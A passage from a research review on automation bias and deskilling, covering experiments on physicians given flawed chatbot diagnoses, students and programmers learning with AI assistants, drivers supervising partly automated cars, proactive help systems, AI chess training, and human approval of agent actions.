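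Commission errors are easier to study because researchers can plant bad advice. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendation on each case. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, these physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered sound advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. About 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical publication.

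The averages understate the effect, because both groups had good advice on half of the cases. If the planted errors mattered only where they occurred, the physicians who received them scored about 62% on those three cases, about 23 points below the other group. Unlike Skitka's flight experiment, this trial had no group without the aid, so it is unclear whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice. If unaided physicians would also have scored 62% on those cases, the errors only deprived the physicians who received them of useful help. All the physicians in the trial had taken the AI course, so it is also unclear whether the course made them more careful.

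### How a wrong answer differs from a silent alarm

An alarm can fail by staying silent, but a chatbot almost always produces an answer, and a wrong answer usually looks much like a right one. A chatbot's closest equivalent to a silent alarm is an answer that leaves something out. If the clerk in the benefits office asks a chatbot to list the problems with a claim and it lists only three of the four, nothing on her screen shows that one is missing.

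*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) describes an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which experts labelled material with suggestions from a language model. The experts worked more than twice as fast, but their labels shifted towards the model's, and they overlooked several rare but important concepts. These oversights look like omission errors, and they matter because organisations employ experts partly to notice what is rare.

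Unlike an alarm, a chatbot also gives reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes people trust an answer more than it deserves, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that an explanation can help a physician understand and verify a suggested diagnosis.

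In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors made a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to establish much more than the direction of the effect (an odds ratio of 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to almost 6,000). The doctors also tended to rate biased answers as neutral or negative, so some may have sensed that an answer was poor without being able to work out a better one.

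Checking a chatbot can also take more work than checking an alarm. Bahner and colleagues knew which readings would verify each diagnosis in their simulated plant, but nobody could write such a list for every question people ask a chatbot. The clerk can read an unflagged claim in a minute, while a doctor who wants to verify a chatbot's diagnosis may have to work through the whole case, which is the work she hoped to avoid. By the earlier calculation, this extra work makes it reasonable to check less often. If she misses an error and never hears about it, her trust stays intact, as the attentional model predicts.

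One remedy is to add the missing warning that an answer may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The light was based on ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

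The traffic light worked better than the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, perhaps because it singles out the doubtful cases. But the light is also automated, and if all three models make the same mistake, it will stay green beside a wrong answer. A physician who has learned to look for red may then not check. To measure that risk, researchers would need to include cases in which the light is wrong.

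### School mathematics and a new programming library

Several researchers have taken the chatbot away to see what people could then do without it.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics classes in Turkish high schools. Some students practised with OpenAI's GPT-4 language model, some with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. Students with access to AI performed better during practice. The students then took an exam without it.

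Contractor and Reyes (2026) compare the results of such studies in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They report that this study had 839 students and that those with plain GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations below the group without AI. A loss of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. Students with the tutor version scored 0.01 standard deviations below the group without AI, which is practically no difference.

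These students were still learning the material and were compared with classmates who had no AI, so this is evidence of never-skilling, over a few class sessions. The tutor version is easy to oversell, and *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns that the tutor's safeguards reduced a loss in what students could do unaided but did not produce a gain.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 people who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

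Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from a quarter of that size to nearly twice that size. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

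The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to find errors. The gap also matters for complacency, because someone who cannot find errors in code gains little by checking a chatbot's code.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, and they were novices only at Trio. Nobody tested whether their general programming had got worse, so the result is again never-skilling, here with a single tool after half an hour. The participants also received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, which gave them an incentive to let the assistant do the work. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would last.

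Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Four people who had the assistant write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who began by asking questions and ended by handing over all the coding, averaged 35%. Four who kept asking the assistant to fix or verify their code did worst, at 24%, and were the slowest. But seven people who asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. They finished in 22 minutes, so their better scores did not require extra time.

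These groups are very small, and the participants chose how to work. Someone who asks about concepts may be more curious or understand more to begin with. The pattern is a good reason to test different ways of using an assistant, but it does not show that a person who delegates would learn more by asking questions instead.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Liu and colleagues gave some participants an AI assistant and then removed it in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Two experiments used fraction problems, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The assistant was GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". After ten to fifteen minutes the sidebar disappeared, and everyone attempted three more problems without it.

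| Last three problems | Solved: AI group, control | Skipped: AI group, control | Correct among those attempted: AI group, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57%, 73% | 20%, 11% | 71%, 82% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% | 79%, 83% |
| Reading | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% | 83%, 90% |

(The last column follows from the other two.)

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems or failed an attention check. This removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, where the weakest participants could pass by copying answers. The people left in the control group were therefore probably better at fractions from the start than those left in the AI group.

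In the second experiment, everyone first solved three easy problems unaided, and the researchers dropped only those who got none right or failed the attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar that was later removed. With these changes, the gap in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6, though a gap that large would still arise by chance only about one time in fifty. The gap in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3 and was no longer statistically significant.

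The better of the two fraction experiments is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title that AI assistance reduces persistence. The reading experiment is stronger evidence, since the difference between 8% and 1% of problems skipped is unlikely to be chance. In that experiment, the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.

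After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. On the last three problems, those who had sought answers solved 65%, those who had sought hints solved 76%, and the control group solved 77%. Those who had sought answers skipped 13% of problems, and those who had sought hints skipped 5%.

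People who ignored the assistant solved 89%, far more than the control group. The assistant cannot have caused this, since they did not use it. People who turn down free answers are probably keener or more able than average, although the groups had not differed significantly on the opening problems. The people who asked for hints may also have been keener than average. If so, they should have beaten the control group, and their equal score could hide a small loss of skill.

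Deskilling is unlikely to explain these results, because adults do not forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The skipping is a sign of reduced persistence, and Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for it. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. People who never struggle with a problem also do not find out what they are capable of.

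Skipping explains only part of the shortfall, because the AI group also got more of the attempted problems wrong. They may have tried less hard on those too, particularly as nobody's pay depended on correct answers. But the control group had just worked through 11 similar problems by hand and seen the solution after every mistake, while most of the AI group had been getting answers from the AI. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the practice the AI group missed, which is closer to never-skilling than to a loss of motivation.

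### Four weeks of news and twenty minutes of puzzles

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a study from the MIT Media Lab, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 adults judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. At each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot.

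Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when participants discussed an item with the chatbot. A 15.3-point fall in unaided accuracy drew attention. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* mistakenly describes this as a decline from before the study started. The researchers compared accuracy on new items that participants judged immediately after talking to the chatbot in week 0 and in week 4.

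The judgements at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because participants made them two weeks after their last conversation. These fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues accept that short-term dependence or fatigue may explain at least part of the sharper fall later in each session, and that people seem to have recovered somewhat between sessions.

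There was also no group without the chatbot, so the decline may have occurred because participants were bored by the third session or because the later fakes were harder. It came almost entirely from people taking fakes for real. If they had only become readier to call everything real, their accuracy on real items should have risen, but it stayed about the same. So they probably became worse at telling the two apart within a session, whatever the reason. This is weak evidence of deskilling, and better evidence that three conversations with a persuasive chatbot taught people nothing lasting about spotting fakes, although a fairly short course of practice without AI might not have done so either.

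Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, had 132 university graduates solve logic puzzles by putting six objects in order. The participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional help, and then alone again. The "AI" was a simulated tool that always gave correct information. Participants lost a fraction of a point for each request, which revealed the position of one object or three. The tool was much simpler than a chatbot, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy.

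Most participants improved, so the overall result was not deskilling. On average, people whose tool revealed three positions did as well afterwards as people who had no tool. Those whose tool revealed only one did somewhat worse, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suggest that a weak hint interrupts a person's own reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

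People who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles did worse in the last phase than people with similar starting scores who had never asked. They placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99, and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78. People who asked for help less often did about as well as those they were matched with. However, matching on starting scores cannot account for differences in patience.

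Researchers can deal with this problem by randomly varying how tempting the help is. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports such an experiment, also with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when they paid less for it. Between the first and last unaided phases, scores rose by 1.32 when help was cheap, 1.66 when it was expensive and 1.95 when there was none. This order would be expected if help displaces practice. But even on a lenient one-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between cheap help and no help almost one time in ten.

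In both puzzle studies, the possible harm is that people improve less, which Natali and colleagues would call upskilling inhibition. This harm may be greater for people who start with low scores. When Wu and colleagues' tool revealed three positions, low scorers asked for help more often and sooner. The final gap between low and high scorers was wider with the tool than without it, yet low scorers who used the tool were more confident than high scorers that they had found a strategy.

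### People who kept what they gained

Other experiments found that people did better after using AI, even an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates in supervised computer rooms up to 35 minutes each to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Half of the rooms allowed AI, and about 70% of the students in those rooms used it.

Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%, on a five-question test taken without AI straight afterwards. The difference is about a third of a question. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays on the same subject without AI. The later gain in test scores is small (0.21 standard deviations) and somewhat uncertain with a sample of this size, but there is no sign of the harm that Shen and Tamkin found.

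The difference in incentives may explain much of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had to finish quickly and earned the same whatever they learned. The students had a fixed period to study and knew that their performance affected their pay. With the chatbot, they reported spending a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Most used it to explain concepts. Outside a laboratory, students can spend the time an assistant saves on something else. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which uses records from a commercial mathematics platform, reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built.

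The kind of test matters too, since a clear explanation may help people remember facts about gene editing more than it helps them find a fault in code. Students who had the chatbot write for them also lost their advantage within a week, but they were only 9% of the AI users, perhaps seven people, and they had chosen to work that way.

The most encouraging workplace evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who studied customer-service workers with an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues on average, and they kept some of their gains during outages, when it was unavailable. Outages come without warning, as the removal did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so surprise should, if anything, have lowered these workers' measured performance. Contractor and Reyes describe the evidence as consistent with learning.

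These workers had used the assistant for much longer than ten minutes, and they dealt with similar complaints all day. A worker who reads a good reply can use it from memory days later. She also has to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it, which gives her a chance to learn from it. The study was not a randomised trial. Performance in familiar chats is also a narrow measure of skill, because it does not show how the workers would handle a complaint new to both them and the assistant.

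Some results depend on who used the AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another study, by Cruces and colleagues (2026), adults with less education kept some of their gains when they did a task without AI. The first result fits the idea that a person needs some expertise to learn from a machine's work, but the second fits it less well.

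Other studies found no lasting benefit but also no deskilling, since nobody ended up less skilled than when they started. Shen and Tamkin describe research by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training. The consultants could do data science with AI but lost that ability when it was taken away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025) in which 117 people wrote better essays with ChatGPT but showed no detectable difference in how much they learned.

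### Hints, guided tutors and deciding first

If the problem is that people collect answers without practising, an assistant could give hints instead. Hints written by a language model can teach. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those with ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, and those with no help by 1.85%. Learning gains from ChatGPT's help did not differ significantly from those from help written by human tutors.

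Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a specially designed AI tutor with active-learning classes in university physics, and students learned more from the tutor in the short term. The comparison is demanding because active learning is already a good way to teach, but it does not show whether students who rely on such a tutor for a year could manage without it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised an AI mathematics tutor and approved the vast majority of its messages unedited. The researchers say that measuring longer-term effects on learning will take a different kind of study.

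*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, including tutors, practice questions, coaches that asked questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or one term later, and compared the changes in exam scores with those from earlier years.

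In exams without AI, usually on paper and under supervision, students in classes with the tools gained 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). When analyzed by class instead of by student, the gain was 0.26, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Engagement and satisfaction did not change detectably.

The trial is good evidence that students can use AI for months without becoming less able to work alone. It is weaker evidence for any one design, because the average class combined three different functions and the trial was too small to separate their effects. Most of the instructors required students to try a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, which may be what helped. Instructors may also teach with more enthusiasm when they have designed something for their own students. Students in the comparison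 classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial compares purpose-built tools with whatever students were already doing. It provides little evidence about the effect of using AI rather than no AI.

Students whose tutor withholds answers can also easily get them from another AI tool. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and technology in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. Those who used it as a shortcut may be less likely to keep using a tutor that only gives hints.

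Danry, of the MIT news study, told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn. The study offers slight support for this. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be more accurate on fakes they later judged alone (a correlation of 0.29). But the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so one or two such results could arise by chance. Guiding questions also correlated more strongly with people's accuracy before they talked to the chatbot (0.46). The chatbot had instructions to argue with people who were wrong and agree with those who were right, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

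Chen and Gero tested several ways of slowing people down, including asking them questions. Their 24 participants did short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six altered versions. One version replied only with questions, and another made users draft a response before it gave feedback and added ideas. All six versions took longer, felt like more work, and made people feel that the writing was more their own. The effects on what people remembered were less consistent. Some participants also changed how they worked to suit the restrictions, so the same rule could keep one person thinking but merely hinder another.

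The version that asked for a draft is close to the advice that doctors should look at an image before consulting the AI. Chen and Gero cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues that directly tested this timing. Early access to a language model tended to fix which information and positions people considered afterward. Starting alone led to better critical thinking only when people had enough time, so the clerk with a long queue is least likely to benefit from a rule that she must decide first. The experiment measured only how well people reasoned during the task, so to find out whether deciding first preserves a skill, someone would have to enforce the rule for several months and then test people with the chatbot switched off.

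## Systems that decide when to involve the person: cars, proactive assistants and AI agents, 2015 to 2026

A chatbot normally does nothing until its user asks a question. Other systems keep working and involve a person only at certain moments, to ask a driver to take the wheel, offer help to someone who seems stuck, or request permission for a risky step. The person's initiative matters most when the system does not prompt them.

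Partly automated cars are the best-studied case. They steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road and take over whenever the system can't handle a situation. The car doesn't always give a warning, so the driver sometimes has to notice the need to act without one.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. In two of the experiments, 76 drivers spent 30 minutes in a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, following another car at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object about three seconds ahead, either a car-shaped balloon or a garbage bag. The Volvo did not brake, steer or give a warning. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while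 looking at it.

These drivers had good reason to know they might have to act. According to *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), the researchers explained the system's limits to the 76 drivers beforehand, giving objects in the lane as an example, and 60 of the drivers had classroom training. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got a reminder, and a more insistent one if they ignored it. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they crashed about as often as the others and reacted no sooner.

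Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards they had expected the car to act, and about three-quarters said they realised too late, or never, that they had to act themselves. The drivers who crashed reacted later than the others at every stage, and some hit the object without touching the wheel. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation.

These answers need some caution, because someone who has just driven into a balloon has a motive to say that the car should have stopped. The drivers may also have reasonably expected somebody to prevent a crash, since they were on a test track with two researchers in the back seat. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. The object had come into view briefly about 11 seconds before the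 car reached it, so a more watchful driver could have spotted it early.

The 2018 experiments also lacked a group that drove without automated steering, so some of the 21 might have crashed without it too. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) provides a rough comparison. It tested 48 Volvo employees using the same manoeuvre, with the balloon car. Some drove with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver. Others rode in a simulated self-driving car that they did not have to supervise, so they could read or use a phone. Before the obstacle appeared, this car sounded a tone and displayed "Autopilot ending". Once the driver had switched the automation off, a voice said "Drive the car".

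| What the car did | What the driver had to do | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered and kept its distance | Supervise, with no warning of the obstacle | 76 | 21 |
| Kept its distance only | Steer and watch the road | 15 | 0 |
| Drove itself, then asked the driver to take over 9 seconds from the obstacle | Nothing until the request | 17 | 0 |
| Drove itself, then asked 18 seconds from the obstacle | Nothing until the request | 16 | 0 |

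A gap as large as 21 in 76 versus none in 15 would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. But the drivers came from separate studies and may have differed in other ways.

The self-driving results are more surprising, because people who were free to ignore the road did better than people told to watch it. The request to take over gave them time to prepare and made clear who was driving. Drivers who received it early began braking before the obstacle came into view. But all 33 of them got a working request, so the study does not show what someone reading a magazine would have done without one. That person would surely have been in more trouble than a supervising driver.

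*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compares manual and automated driving more directly. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed under the driver's supervision. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when the car was steering than when they drove manually. In manual driving, most of them acted before the hazard forced them to. The automation made no consistent difference to when they first looked at the hazard, so the delay seems to have come between seeing it and acting. This is good evidence that people take less initiative while automation is on, though it does not show that they drive worse once it is off.

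### What an attention reminder teaches

Partly automated cars can remind drivers to pay attention when they stop watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and MIT's AgeLab studied what happens as drivers get used to these reminders. They followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles.

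At that time, Autopilot measured the driver's attention only by the force on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands for a short while, it displayed an icon, a flashing blue light and a written message. The driver could clear these warnings by turning the wheel slightly, tapping the turn signal or moving a dial. Otherwise, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop, and the driver could not turn Autopilot on again for the rest of the trip.

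Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers also cleared the reminders about half a second faster after the first week. But they looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel more often, during the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after. Once a reminder stopped, they took their hands off again sooner than they had at first. Someone who saw only the car's log of responses might therefore wrongly conclude that the drivers had become more attentive.

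IIHS president David Harkey says such a system can train people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* recalled listening to music or talking on the phone and said, "I forgot to do the nudging". That driver seems to have treated the nudge as a chore separate from watching the road.

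The Tesla study was small and had no comparison group. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so a change in that person's habits could have substantially changed the escalation rate. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Some of those drivers may have been paying attention and sensibly answered a false alarm with a quick nudge of the wheel. The number of warnings is therefore a poor measure of complacency, but false alarms do not explain why drivers looked away more often.

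On the Swedish test track, a researcher watched the drivers' eyes to decide when to trigger reminders, and these kept the drivers' eyes on the road. Drivers therefore seem to learn whatever behaviour silences a reminder, whether nudging the wheel or looking at the road. Looking is far more useful, but the 21 drivers who crashed were looking. Neither kind of reminder tested whether drivers understood that they might have to act.

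More insistent reminders may not help much either. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, followed 29 drivers around Boston who each drove a Volvo S90 with a partial automation system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. All three were more likely to use a phone, eat or do something else with their hands and eyes when Pilot Assist was on than when they drove manually. In the two earlier groups, this distraction increased in the second half of the month. The third group's reminders escalated in colour and sound, yet these drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist on in both halves of the month.

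The new reminders probably did not cause this. The third group did more motorway driving, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the earlier groups heard more about its limits. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Someone may turn it on because they want to eat a sandwich, which would make the automation look more distracting than it is. The increase over the month in the two earlier groups is harder to explain this way, unless drivers also changed when they used it.

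How much trouble it is to step in may also affect whether people do. Some systems switch off as soon as the driver steers, while Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver makes adjustments within the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. The survey asked about situations that make most drivers nervous. Compared with other owners, those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say that they would drive hands-free at such moments. The researcher Alexandra Mueller suggests that people may hesitate to intervene when they would then have to reactivate the system "again and again". The survey covers only what owners said they would do, and people who buy a Ford may differ from people who buy a Tesla. Still, a person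 who doesn't intervene may have noticed the problem but found intervening a nuisance.

### Help that appears by itself

A proactive assistant offers help before anyone asks for it. This could solve the problem seen among the doctors in Montreal, who rarely tapped the button for a drug review. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, note that people filling in surveys behave in much the same way, with often fewer than 10% using optional explanations. (This team, from Munich and Mannheim, is separate from the Liu and colleagues who tested people on fractions.)

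Researchers built an assistant that tried to detect when someone was struggling, using sensors on two fingers and mouse movements. The 32 participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works. When the readings passed a threshold, the assistant displayed a message offering help. Anyone who accepted could select part of the question for a language model to explain.

Each participant first answered 20 questions that the researchers used to calibrate the system, then three more sets of 20 in random order. In one set, the system adjusted its threshold sensibly, for example by offering help more readily after a person had answered wrongly without it. The researchers reversed these adjustments in another set and made them random in the third.

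| Set of 20 questions | Correct | Offers of help accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, always first | 41% | |
| Well-timed help | 62% | 9.8 |
| Randomly timed help | 55% | 6.8 |
| Mistimed help | 51% | 6.0 |

The rise from 41% to 62% exaggerates the benefit of good timing, because everyone did the calibration set first and had some practice by the later sets. The gain over randomly timed help, which is the fairer comparison, was 7 percentage points, or between one and two questions in 20. People also accepted about three more offers when help was well timed, so some of this gain may come from getting more help. The system also knew whether each answer was right, which a real assistant often would not.

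In interviews afterwards, several participants described waiting for help. One said the system had helped more in an earlier set and that in a later one "I kept waiting for it". Another was frustrated for the same reason. A third had felt relaxed in one set "because I knew the AI would help me anyway". Liu and colleagues interpret such remarks as a sign that people may delay acting because they hope for help.

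These are remarks from interviews, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone started fewer things without a prompt. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting such a change, because participants had no button for requesting help and could only wait for an explanation to be offered. The time people took varied greatly and did not differ significantly between the sets, so it does not show whether the change occurred. A better test would give everyone a help button, stop the automatic offers, and compare how long people sat idle before working on a question or asking about it. It would also need a group that had never received automatic offers.

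Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, compared help on request with automatic help. Their 66 participants solved sliding-block puzzles that required clearing a path for a red car. A third had no help, a third could press a button to have the computer make some moves, and a third received those moves automatically after a period of inactivity whose length they had chosen beforehand. Participants started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents for each move the computer made. They earned the average of what they had left.

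All three groups made similar progress, and the two groups with help used about the same amount of it. People with the timer tended to rate the help as more useful (5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the button group), but this difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people used or how far they got. Several people in the button group wanted the computer to step in when they were stuck, as the timer would have done.

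People with the timer sat idle for an average of 7.3 seconds before help arrived, against 4.7 seconds for those who pressed the button. The delay doesn't necessarily show passivity, because it was partly built in: the timer helped only people who had stopped moving. But the timer does reward inaction, since a person who tries another move resets it and has to wait longer. The experiment was too short to show whether people learn to sit still, and it didn't test what they would do after the help was taken away.

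People may also resist help they didn't ask for. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025), 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and others read that the help had come unasked. Unrequested help made people more likely to say that they questioned their own competence, and those who felt this way were less willing to accept the help. This self-doubt increased by about 0.25 standard deviations when the help came from ChatGPT and by about 0.8 standard deviations when it came from a colleague.

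A second experiment, with 571 workers, tested an AI that asked before helping and another that had already drafted the presentation. Workers found both more threatening than help they had requested, with no significant difference between the two. Asking first may therefore not be enough to make people comfortable.

This seems to conflict with the Munich study, in which 22 of the 32 participants said they valued unprompted help. One likely reason is that few people mind not knowing how a turbocharger works, while a presentation for a client reflects on their competence at work. Harari and Amir also asked people what they would do in an imagined situation rather than observing what they did. But if the reaction is real, it should protect some people from dependence, because a worker who resents and dismisses an assistant's offers still has to do the work.

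### A chess program with one extra button

Most of these studies raise the concern that people who receive prompts will stop acting by themselves, but an experiment with chess students found more harm from help that they had to request. Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited more than 200 students from chess clubs for 12 weeks of training against a computer. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the software, an automatic alert at important positions told all the students that there was a best move but not what it was. After the student moved, the program confirmed the choice or showed the missed move.

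The researchers randomly gave some students an extra button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it. When tested without AI help at the end, these students had improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who had only the alerts, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, Hamsa Bastani says the difference was still there weeks after the training ended.

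Students pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. They knew this was bad for them. One said that using it "won't win me games against humans later on". More skilled players overused the button too, though having it harmed the most motivated students less. The harm came from pressing it at positions that a student could have worked out with some effort. Pressing it at very easy or very hard positions made little difference.

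The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made the games less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this alone would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, accounting for a little under half of the difference. The rest presumably came from learning less in each game. So part of the harm resembles the loss of persistence that other researchers saw after people used a chatbot, but here it appeared as less practice over three months.

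Both groups received the same alerts, so the experiment doesn't show whether automatic prompts are better for people than help on request. It shows only that adding a source of answers reduced learning. A third group without alerts might have improved by more than 64%, or by less.

The result complicates the claim that prompting makes people passive. Students who received alerts for 12 weeks still got much better at playing without them, although their regular coaching must have helped. An alert marks an important position but leaves the student to find the move, which is the skill chess players practise. The move-reveal button removed that work. The students who pressed it did so on their own initiative, so choosing to ask a machine for help does not mean a person can manage without it.

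The alerts could still have done harm that this comparison would miss. In an ordinary game, players have to recognise critical moments themselves. If the alerts kept students from learning to do this, both groups would have suffered equally. To find out, the researchers could give some students no alerts, then test everyone on positions from complete games, only a few of them critical, and record where each player stops to think.

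The Montreal doctors seldom asked for a drug review, but unlike the chess students, they got no alert when there was something to ask about. People may therefore underuse help on request when they can't see that they need it, and overuse it when they can. Bastani suggests limiting the number of requests or making students wait 30 seconds for a hint, which would address only overuse.

### Approving what an agent does

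An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending messages, and may ask a person to approve some of them. The person supervising it is much like the driver of a partly automated car, and has to respond sensibly to its requests and notice when something goes wrong between them. None of the driving, puzzle or chess experiments gave people an agent to supervise, so their results can only suggest what to look for.

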